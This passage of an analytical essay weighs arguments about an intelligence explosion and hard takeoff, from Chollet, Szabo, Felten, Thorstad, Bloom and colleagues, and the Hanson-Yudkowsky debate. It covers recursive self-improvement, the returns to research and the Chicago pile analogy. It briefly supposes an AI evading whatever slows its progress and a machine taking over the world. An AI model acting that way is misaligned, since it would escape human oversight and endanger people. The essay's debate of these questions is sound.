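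Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a more systematic version of the worry. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. He thought none of them would succeed by 2045. The most capable current systems came from something like the third approach. Engineers trained large neural networks on huge collections of text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain and with only a partial understanding of the networks themselves. Whether or not this approach leads to AGI, it has gone much further than Knapp's argument from ignorance would suggest.

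Athena Andreadis, the molecular biologist, argued that minds need bodies. In the essay that Futurismic quotes, she says that moving a brain into another body would fail because nerve cells start to deteriorate within seconds of the brain's electrical activity stopping. A brain recreated in a computer would lack the signals from the body and its surroundings that large parts of the brain exist only to interpret. Without those signals, the brain can misjudge to the point of hallucination, as in phantom limb pain. She also thought a mind without context might lose empathy.

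This is a serious objection to uploading but hardly one to AGI, since a system that engineers design or train from scratch has no missing limbs to hallucinate. The obvious reply for uploads is to simulate the body too. Andreadis anticipated this and said that anyone who could recreate the entire universe in virtual reality would be "in god territory". But an upload would need only a plausible stream of sensations, which is still hard to produce but far easier than simulating a universe.

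Philosophers have raised deeper doubts about thinking machines. Searle denied that running a program is enough to give a machine real understanding, Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by manipulating symbols according to rules. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that an intelligence explosion doesn't require the AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be a mechanical system of some kind, so engineers might build another. Muehlhauser also didn't assume a classical computing architecture when he argued for an explosion.

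The reply works as a defense of the possibility of artificial minds, but its users tend to overlook that hard takeoff also needs an AGI that people can copy, speed up and edit like other software. If Penrose were right, an artificial mind might be a delicate quantum device that had to be manufactured one at a time, and most of the reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff would no longer apply. Searle's objection would not rule out a takeoff if a machine could design better machines without understanding anything.

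In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. He would have trouble taking a skeptic's estimate of 0.01 seriously, because it would require an insight into how human thought works that he doesn't think anyone has. Knapp's own premise, that we know very little about thinking, is a good reason not to be nearly certain that machines can't think.

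### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet objects to the self-improvement loop itself. In 2012 he wrote that the notion of an intelligence explosion made no sense, for reasons to do with the definition of intelligence, but he did not explain them there. He gave his reasons in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

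Chollet, as quoted by Yudkowsky, objects that believers in a hard takeoff picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can be improved independently of its situation. He thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence. Humans and octopuses are each good at being what they are, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, never acquire language or ordinary human abilities. If he is right, upgrading the brain alone won't do much, and the premise that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement is doubtful.

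He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the average covers mostly patternless worlds, and we don't live in one.

He illustrates it with coin tosses. Laplace's rule of succession is a method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of being heads:

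(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3. A predictor that considers every possible sequence of tosses equally likely gives heads 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row, because it assumes that a thousand heads followed by a tail is just as likely as a thousand and one heads. Laplace's rule does much better wherever coins have a stable bias, and only slightly worse if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, and soon predicts the next toss with confidence if heads and tails strictly alternate, while Laplace's rule stays near 1/2.

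So one method can be more general than another in any world that has patterns, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Yudkowsky adds that humans have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, and that people could probably learn to work octopus arms by remote control, perhaps with the help of machine-learning software.

Kelly makes the related objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But a takeoff requires a machine that is better than people at whatever skills AI research uses, and that doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

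Chollet's example of feral children is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky points out that evolution has no reason to build in what the environment always supplies. Human sight also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but the light doesn't contain the design of the visual system. He then cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days without human games and became far better than any person. A human novice needs books and strong opponents, but AlphaGo Zero learned without the culture that Chollet considered essential.

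Go is a very favorable example, though, because the program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. Nothing comparable exists for most of medicine or manufacturing. AI research is somewhere in between. A program can test a small change to its code in minutes, but testing a new way to train a large system requires training one. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger against the premise that a round of improvement takes hours or days than against the idea of improvement itself. Yudkowsky said he was judging only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, not making the whole case for an explosion.

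In the 2012 post, Chollet called intelligence "a meta-skill that defines your ability to gain new skills", which sounds like something a machine could have more or less of. He later designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzles to test for it. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes him as saying that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest test of fluid intelligence he could make and that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. By Chollet's account, a system that passes has some ability to adapt, which is close to the general intelligence whose existence he denied in 2017. But passing wouldn't show that a machine could increase this ability by working on itself, as an intelligence explosion requires.

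### Szabo on limits and specialists

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, conceded more than most critics. He agreed that computers can help make themselves smarter, as they have done since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, and that the resulting growth might for a time look exponential or faster. But he called the idea of "the Singularity" as a single event beyond which nobody can predict incoherent. By that standard, he wrote, the stock market is a permanent singularity. This is a fair criticism of Vinge's event horizon school, but the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on unpredictability.

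Szabo also argued that exponential growth must eventually level off into an S-shaped curve. Computing requires matter, and nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can draw on grows at most with the cube of time. Any quantity that kept doubling at a fixed interval would eventually exceed that limit.

A reader replied, much as a commenter did about Landauer's limit, that the physical limits are too remote to matter much. Suppose that AI levels off at a million times human ability, on whatever measure, which is about twenty doublings above human level. Reaching that level would take about three weeks if each doubling took a day, and forty years if each took two years. The ceiling would help us choose between a hard takeoff and a soft one only if it were close to human level, and Szabo gave no reason to think it is.

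Szabo's argument about learning is stronger. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score them and breed from the best. These work well for electric circuits, which computers can simulate accurately, but poorly where simulation is poor, which includes most of the physical world. Szabo added that evolving better evolutionary algorithms is useless, because the only way to score a candidate is to run it in full. This is a direct objection to very short rounds of self-improvement, and it also applies to modern systems. Better researchers might need fewer trials, but they would still have to wait for those trials to finish.

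He also expected specialized machines to beat any general intelligence in the marketplace, just as calculators beat people at arithmetic. If so, nobody would make money from an AGI, and perhaps nobody would build one.

### Claims that newer systems have overtaken

That prediction now looks wrong. A single commercial model can translate, write programs, summarise documents and interpret images, which used to require separate systems. Specialized programs are still better at chess and arithmetic, but a general model can use them as tools, so it doesn't have to beat them.

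Szabo also wrote that a store of knowledge such as Wikipedia is "nearly meaningless" to a computer. Today's language models learn from such material and answer questions about it. Philosophers can still ask whether the models understand it, but the practical obstacle Szabo described is mostly gone.

Knapp's 2011 list of computers' weaknesses has held up no better. He wrote that they were poor at recognising patterns, handling ambiguity and learning, and that grandmasters could still outplay them through long-term strategy. The chess claim was already out of date, and the others were reasonable at the time but no longer are. He also thought our limited understanding of intelligence would hold back human-level AI for centuries. That forecast now looks much too confident, although people still disagree about whether AGI is near.

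The evidence for Stross's view is mixed. One commenter on his essay mentioned an old argument that a machine would need consciousness to understand language, take hints, drive a car or play chess. Machines now do all four to a useful standard, and nobody had to give them a need for sleep or an unstable temperament. That supports Stross's view that buyers would get the abilities without the human baggage. But companies also sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they use such agents in AI research, so machines built to serve can do a fair amount of the work that he assigned to whoever directs them.

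Success with text and code does not address other objections. It is little evidence about whether anyone can upload a human brain, which was Andreadis's subject. No language test can meet the standard Stross gave an interviewer in 2011, when he said he would start stocking up on canned food once he saw a household robot that could clean a toilet or put a new hem on a pair of jeans.

The failure of these predictions does not establish hard takeoff either. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* calls the no-singularity view reasonable in the 2000s but wrong in hindsight. It argues that the explosion school was wrong too, because AI breakthroughs tend to open new fields rather than set off chains of further breakthroughs. The new abilities make AGI more believable, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast an AGI would improve itself, because large human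 teams developed them over years.

### The rapture of the nerds

Critics have long called the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* says that both events happen at a specific moment, rest on faith in things unseen, and promise victory over death. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* describes Vinge's 1993 paper as partly "secular prophecy".

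Two of these parallels apply to some believers more than others. Kurzweil predicts dates, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include any. Some believers hope a friendly superintelligence might bring victory over death, but this is not one of the argument's premises.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) make the serious accusation in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They claim that neither reasoning nor observation supports the belief, so those who hold it are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. A commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a forum thread, answered that if the Bringsjords had reasons to think the Singularity improbable, they should give those reasons. The commenter is right, because the label "fideist" follows only after someone has shown that the arguments fail, and by then it adds nothing. A better objection in the same thread is that people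 have worked on AI for decades without reaching human level, which suggests that human-level minds aren't very good at AI research, and a new human-level AI might not be either.

Some of Anissimov's own statements gave the critics material. He urged readers to give at least 5% of their income to reducing existential risk, or to find a job in the field if they wanted their lives to "actually mean something". In the comments on Futurismic, a reader quoted him as saying that a technology's importance depends largely on whether it contributes to superintelligence, and "the rest is just decoration". Stross objected there that nobody should plan on a singularity arriving in time to save us, just as an engineer shouldn't plan around a material that doesn't exist yet. Anissimov replied that people can work for a Singularity without staking their lives on it, and that the picture of nerds imitating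 fundamentalists was popular because it was so appealing. His reply answers that caricature, but the "decoration" remark is harder to explain.

Dale Carrico, the rhetorician who answered Anissimov's case for molecular manufacturing with "So what?", took this objection furthest. He argued that transhumanists inflate real subjects such as medicine, computing and materials science into superintelligence, endless life and limitless abundance. In his account, they then form a subculture around a future they imagine together and mistake their shared enthusiasm for knowledge. Jones expresses a similar suspicion with the phrase "belief-package". Carrico is right that a group of enthusiasts can slide from "possible" to "probable" without noticing. But he criticizes the people rather than the premises, and wishful thinkers could still be right about how AI research compounds.

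An idea's origins don't show whether it is right. According to Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, Stross followed his essay with a post about Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox thinker whose philosophy anticipated much of the extropians'. Fedorov hoped that science would raise the dead and settle them on other planets. He also influenced Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight. Rockets now fly, but science has not raised the dead, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the religious origin the two ideas shared.

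Anyone can call an opponent's argument religious. When Anissimov called an argument by the Futurisms bloggers religious, one of them wrote in The New Atlantis that Anissimov's post was "intellectually lazy". In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agrees that the Singularity is not itself a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

The resemblance is a fair reason to give believers' testimony less weight. Suppose that people who badly want to live forever would believe in the Singularity with probability 0.9 if it were coming and 0.8 if it were not. Someone who gives the Singularity a 10% chance and learns that such a person believes in it should raise that estimate only to about 11%. A thousand like-minded believers add little more evidence, because they share the same wish and read the same books. Financial motives can have a similar effect.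 Szabo called the Singularity a nifty concept for marketing AI research to investors, and Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AI drives industry practice and fuels corporate rhetoric.

Doubts about people's motives don't affect an argument that others can check for themselves. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for MIRI's later belief that AI will probably kill everyone, though fear might be a better one. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* examines a 2010 thought experiment about a future superintelligence that alarmed members of the forum where it appeared, and shows how it draws on older religious arguments.

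The parallel is most useful for showing where a mistake is likely. People who hope to escape death have a motive to expect the Singularity early, and in 2012 Chollet remarked sarcastically on the "weird coincidence" that it was forecast to arrive just in time to save its proponents from old age. That motive is a reason to distrust the forecast dates, but it has much less bearing on how far an AGI could improve itself once built.

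## What records of technological growth show

Kurzweil gets his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he models on Moore's law. As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, he thinks each technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then flattening out. In his account, each new technology builds on earlier ones and climbs more steeply, as transistors did after vacuum tubes, and this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to steady exponential growth.

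Kurzweil extends this curve far beyond computers. It starts with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and runs through the origin of life, brains capable of abstract thought and human technology to the Singularity in the mid-2040s. He plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. He combined fifteen lists from other compilers, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to answer the charge that he had picked convenient milestones.

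Using other people's lists protects Kurzweil from his own bias, but all the compilers share a bias toward recent events, which people know more about and care more about. Someone choosing thirty turning points will probably include both the telephone and the computer, which are less than a century apart, and skip hundreds of millions of years of bacterial evolution. The gaps between events on such a list would shrink toward the present even if important changes had come at a constant rate.

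Others had already extrapolated such curves to infinity. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which, Thorstad notes, world population reached infinity in 2026. The actual population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and is now a little over 8 billion. In 2019 United Nations demographers expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

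Thorstad uses the population example to support a warning for which he cites Theodore Modis, who forecasts technology by fitting S-curves. Fast growth usually flattens, and people who extend the steep part of a curve miss this. The standard S-curve is the logistic, on which a quantity A grows according to

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/L)

Here r is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. When A is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the exponential rate, so the two curves look the same on a chart. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved, and from then on the yearly gains shrink. Kevin Kenny, a reader of the CITP posts, commented that this turning point is almost impossible to predict until you have nearly reached it.

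Kurzweil already accepts that growth in each technology levels off, so Modis's objection matters only if growth across the whole series of technologies levels off too. Past data can't show whether it will, because the early part of an enormous S-curve looks just like an exponential. The objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give specific dates, but like Szabo's argument about S-curves, it doesn't show that growth is near its limit.

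### What Moore's law measures

Thorstad reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase that matches the doubling every two years in Moore's law. CITP uses the name for a different claim, that the speed and capacity of computers double every eighteen months, and calculates a roughly ten-billion-fold increase over about the same period. The two increases differ by a factor of about 300, and neither measures how intelligent computers are or how much good they do. In a second post, CITP says that better computers improve human health only slowly, because each doubling of computing power helps less than the one before.

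Nordmann objected in 2008 to the way singularitarians extend Moore's law into the future and into other fields. He argued that the law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent heavily to keep up with it. The same companies expected physical limits to end it eventually. He complained that singularitarians took for granted that nanotechnology would keep it going, then applied the same curve to biotechnology and brain science.

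One of Nordmann's examples is communication between brains and computers. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006, so enthusiasts expected the link to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit. Removing that limit would require a much better understanding of how thoughts relate to events in the brain, and no one could tell from the trend in transmission rates when that understanding would come.

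He also doubted that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. He was born in 1956 and thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made much less difference. A reader called TomC replied with a long list of later changes, from pacemakers to the internet. Both lists have the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because they depend on what their makers consider important. TomC's better point was that a history of acceleration is "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition" for self-improving AI.

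### Progress in what?

Whether progress is exponential depends on what is measured. Transistor counts have doubled every two years. Output per person in the United States has also grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, but at about 2% a year, so it takes around 35 years to double. Life expectancy in rich countries has risen by roughly two years per decade, which is closer to linear growth. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

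Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* proposes measuring the Singularity by the growth of the world economy, on the grounds that smarter machines matter because they get things done. By its figures, the economy doubles about every fifteen years and computing power about every year. Economic growth is a sensible measure of a takeoff's effects but would be a poor warning sign, because an AI could improve greatly inside one company before the world economy showed any change.

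### Computer chess

Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote CITP's posts, used chess to argue that exponential inputs need not produce exponential results. From the 1980s to 2017, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, and their algorithms improved at a similar rate. But their ratings under Elo, the system chess officials use, rose in nearly a straight line, by about 50 points a year. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the points in their games.

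Felten argued that there will be no intelligence explosion if designing machines is like playing chess. He supposed that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T over time T, which is only slightly faster than linearly. He said nobody could know whether machine design works this way, but his background in computational complexity theory made him think it very plausible.

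Some readers answered that a steady rise in Elo is an exponential improvement in quality. Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by exponentiating the scale. His exponentiated version of Elo, "ExpElo", makes the same predictions but uses the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference.

The Elo formula contains an exponential measure that is easy to interpret, the ratio of game points a player wins to those it loses against a fixed opponent. Every 400 points of Elo multiply this ratio by ten, so at 50 Elo points a year it doubles about every 2.4 years. Over the same games, a program's rating can therefore rise linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

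Felten preferred Elo because it predates the argument about AI and because the U.S. Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly, 200 points apart. Those are good reasons to think Elo fits the way players talk about skill, but they don't make it a fair measure of research, the output that matters in a takeoff. Another reader, Sami Liedes, argued that chess results only put players in order, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but not of tasks such as image recognition, where people can count mistakes. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten complained more generally that people can always find a measure afterwards that fits a straight line.

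Chess also has a ceiling, because no one can do better than perfect play. Felten cited an estimate by the computer scientist Ken Regan that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. At the time, the program Stockfish was rated about 3400 and AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, perhaps 3500. AI research may have a ceiling too, but nobody has a comparable estimate of where it is.

AlphaZero raises another difficulty for Felten's argument. His graph tracked the best conventional chess programs over three decades, but AlphaZero taught itself to play at a superhuman level in a few hours. A field can progress slowly while a single system passes through the whole human range very quickly, and hard takeoff is a claim about the single system. However, chess is as favorable a case for such a system as Go was for AlphaGo Zero.

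In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten says that on tasks where people can count errors, an AI's error rate tends to fall exponentially while the human rate stays the same. The AI adds no value until it is better than people, then adds a lot in a short time, then adds little more because few errors remain. Over a long period, the benefit looks like a single step. Felten sees this as a problem for the Singularity, but a reader asked whether a sudden step was itself a kind of singularity. That is a good question if the task is AI research, since a company would have reason to switch from human to machine researchers once the machines were better.

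### The cost of keeping up Moore's law

These records are more useful when compared with the amount of research the progress took. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) concluded that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

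For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that chip density grew at a constant rate from 1971 to 2014. It adds up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and converts the total to an equivalent number of researchers. That number rose by a factor of 18, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

The factor depends on which spending the economists count. Their most conservative measure gives 8, a broad one gives 26, and counting only Intel, or only Intel and its competitor AMD, gives about 350. The result could be misleading if they missed a lot of spending in the early years, so they included companies that are no longer well known. An unnoticed contribution from another field, such as materials science, would make research productivity look higher, so it can't explain the decline.

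They found declines almost everywhere else they looked. Research productivity in the whole U.S. economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Among the case studies, only one of their two measures for cotton showed an improvement. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the finding beyond the United States.

By the economists' measure, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case in the study, even though the factor of 18 suggests steep ones. The economists assume that research productivity falls in proportion to A^(−β), where A is the level of a technology. The larger β is, the more each advance adds to the difficulty of the next. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy.

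Each time chip density doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes about 15% more researchers (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the whole economy, it takes more than ten times as many researchers each time productivity doubles (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6). Chip research effort grew 18-fold because density doubled more than twenty times.

### Curves and returns

A takeoff requires each improvement to lead to at least one more, so Singularitarians have to account for the returns to research in the historical records, even if they set aside the shape of the growth curve.

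Suppose an AI does all the research on its own software and finds a way to run on half the computing power. The same computers can now run twice as many copies, which roughly doubles the research effort. If doubling efficiency again in the same time would take only 15% more effort, the next doubling will come sooner and progress will accelerate. If it would take ten times the effort, progress will slow down unless someone supplies more computers.

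By this test, the best-known number skeptics cite slightly supports an explosion. But that number comes from chips, and the returns to research on AI software could be much better or worse. New chips also need new factories, so even an explosion in chip design would have to wait for them to be built.

Bostrom made a similar argument from Moore's law in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used "recalcitrance" to mean the design effort needed to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. He supposed that capacity had been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance fell as systems improved. In his model, once a system supplies the design effort itself, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

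Thorstad replies that Bostrom misread the record, because effort had increased 18-fold and intelligence had not grown as fast as hardware. The increase in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. If 18 times the effort sustained a 33-million-fold increase in transistors, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of almost two million. Recalcitrance is effort per unit, so in hardware it fell nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. The gap between hardware and intelligence is a bigger problem for him, but measuring it requires choosing a scale for intelligence, and Felten had the same difficulty with chess.

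### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad grants that machines might approach human-level general intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that very fast growth would follow.

Thorstad thinks advocates of an intelligence explosion need extraordinary evidence because it would be an extraordinary event. He finds little such evidence in the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped create the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. One critic, a commenter named RobertM, asked what evidence short of an actual explosion would convince Thorstad. Data on returns to AI research would be a reasonable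 answer, since they could support either side before any takeoff began.

Thorstad also argues, citing Bloom and colleagues, that good ideas get harder to find. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, replied in a discussion below Harris's (2024) summary of the paper that standard economic models allow faster-than-exponential growth even when ideas become much harder to find. The models require that AI can do most useful work and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that anyone could overcome them in a model by assuming enough growth elsewhere. Sevilla's argument shows that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas can't rule out an explosion. But an economy turns output into AI workers by building chips and power stations, so his argument supports rapid economic growth better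 than it supports a takeoff within weeks.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to hard takeoff. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. Doing ten years of research in one month would require a 120-fold speedup, so less than 1% of the work could stay at its old pace. In the same discussion, the commenter calebp replied that AI researchers can work around shortages, for example by designing programs that learn from less data or using computing power to generate more. That weakens the claim that a single missing input would stop progress, but each workaround still takes time to test.

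Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits matter for hardware, but they have much less to do with how much software on existing machines can improve.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. He invited his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that was growing exponentially, and said no one had. Researchers have since proposed the length of task an AI system can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially, though that result also depends on the choice of scale.

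### From human researchers to copied ones

All the data on research productivity comes from human researchers, so it may not apply to AI. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing, and concludes that AI researchers would face the same decline in productivity. He is probably right about this, because a hard discovery doesn't become easier when the researcher is software. But the decline doesn't limit how quickly research effort can grow. The effective number of researchers working on chips grew by about 7% a year, while a company with spare computers could double its number of AI researchers in a day.

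Some of the decline in human research productivity might not carry over to AI. The economist Ben Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn before they could contribute. AI copies could avoid most of that delay, since one copy can learn a subject and pass everything it knows to the others. Bloom and colleagues also mention that companies may have moved toward "defensive" research that protects their market position. If so, some of the fall in productivity reflects business strategy rather than a shortage of ideas.

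Copying AI researchers may not produce proportionally more ideas. Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, but they acknowledge that researchers duplicate one another's work. They expect this duplication to be worse when research expands suddenly than when it grows over decades, and a hard takeoff would be very sudden. Identical copies might be especially likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Research spending also pays for equipment and materials, so the human record shows what happens when these grow along with the number of researchers. If a company added a million AI researchers without adding computers for their experiments, most of them would have to wait to run those experiments.

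## Arguments from evolution, brains and economic history

No human researcher has ever redesigned a brain and then used it to work on the next design, so records of human research provide only limited evidence of what an AI would do with that ability. Both sides have therefore looked for earlier events that resemble a takeoff. Many of their comparisons come from a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, along with guest pieces by Shulman and James Miller and a transcript of a second debate between the two men, held in person in 2011.

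*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that within weeks or hours one AI would pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast" but Hanson objected to "local". In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson said he was opposing the claim that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement might become able to take over the world over a weekend. He accepted that change could be rapid, and thought the whole world economy might soon double every few weeks.

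### Why Yudkowsky expected jumps

Yudkowsky thought AI progress would be uneven and gave several reasons, three of them in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). One is the cascade, a series of different developments in which each makes the next more likely. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Farm surpluses also supported people who spent their whole lives on one subject. He suspected that one such specialist added more to human thought than a hundred farmers who pondered it now and then. A steady effort can therefore produce a sudden jump if it happens to start a cascade.

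In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes the next input, as when a business reinvests its profits.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. They never evolve general addition, because the special cases cover almost everything they meet. A person who understands addition can add any numbers without learning each case separately.

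He gave the most weight to recursion. Natural selection shaped how human brains learn and reason. People used those brains to invent methods such as science, used the methods to gather knowledge, and used the knowledge to build things, but nothing they built changed how their neurons work. Suppose someone gives an AI the seemingly ordinary programming job of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. Because the AI's own memory runs on such a method, it can install the new one and do all its later work, including programming, with a better memory.

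Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Someone who spends $10 of interest every year has received $30 after three years, while using the interest to buy more bonds produces compound growth. He added that real self-improvement would be much too irregular to follow any such simple formula.

Finney, the programmer from the extropian list, asked in the comments what "better" meant. He pointed out that a new method might store memories faster but retrieve them more slowly, and he did not expect to find significant improvements to many standard algorithms himself. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what it used its memory for, so it could judge the trade-off. He accepted that human programmers would still be responsible for most of the progress of an AI without that understanding. He expected the real takeoff to begin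 when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

### The Chicago pile

His best-known comparison is with the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1.

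In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in a court beneath a University of Chicago stadium. Fermi calculated that k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On December 2, with layer 57 in place and neutron-absorbing rods suppressing the reaction, the team withdrew the last rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing roughly 16,000-fold before Fermi stopped the reaction.

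A reaction with a k of 0.9994 fades, even though 0.9994 is almost the same as 1.0006. Someone who knew only how the first 56 layers had behaved would have had no reason to worry about adding a 57th.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds a detail that matters more for takeoff speed. About 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. The Chicago pile needed these late neutrons to get k above 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster than it did in the pile with the same k.

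The equivalent quantity for AI is the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes, including training and testing. At a growth factor of 1.0006 per generation, capability doubles in about 1,150 generations. If each round took a day, that would be a little over three years, too slow for a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he intended "no argument by analogy", and he pointed out several differences. Neutrons are all alike, but an AI has to find a new improvement each time because it can't make the same one to the same line of code twice. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate k in advance, and nobody understands thinking that well. A pile of uranium does nothing to stop people from pushing a rod back in, but an AI might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down.

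A reader of the original post thought the story fitted Hanson better, because Fermi had made a precise prediction from a theory he had good reason to trust, and Hanson was at least claiming to do the same. Yudkowsky had offered general warnings that such predictions can fail, without saying where Hanson's went wrong. The comparison shows that a gradual change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, but it gives no reason to think that AI research has a similar threshold, or that one is near.

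### Stall or explode

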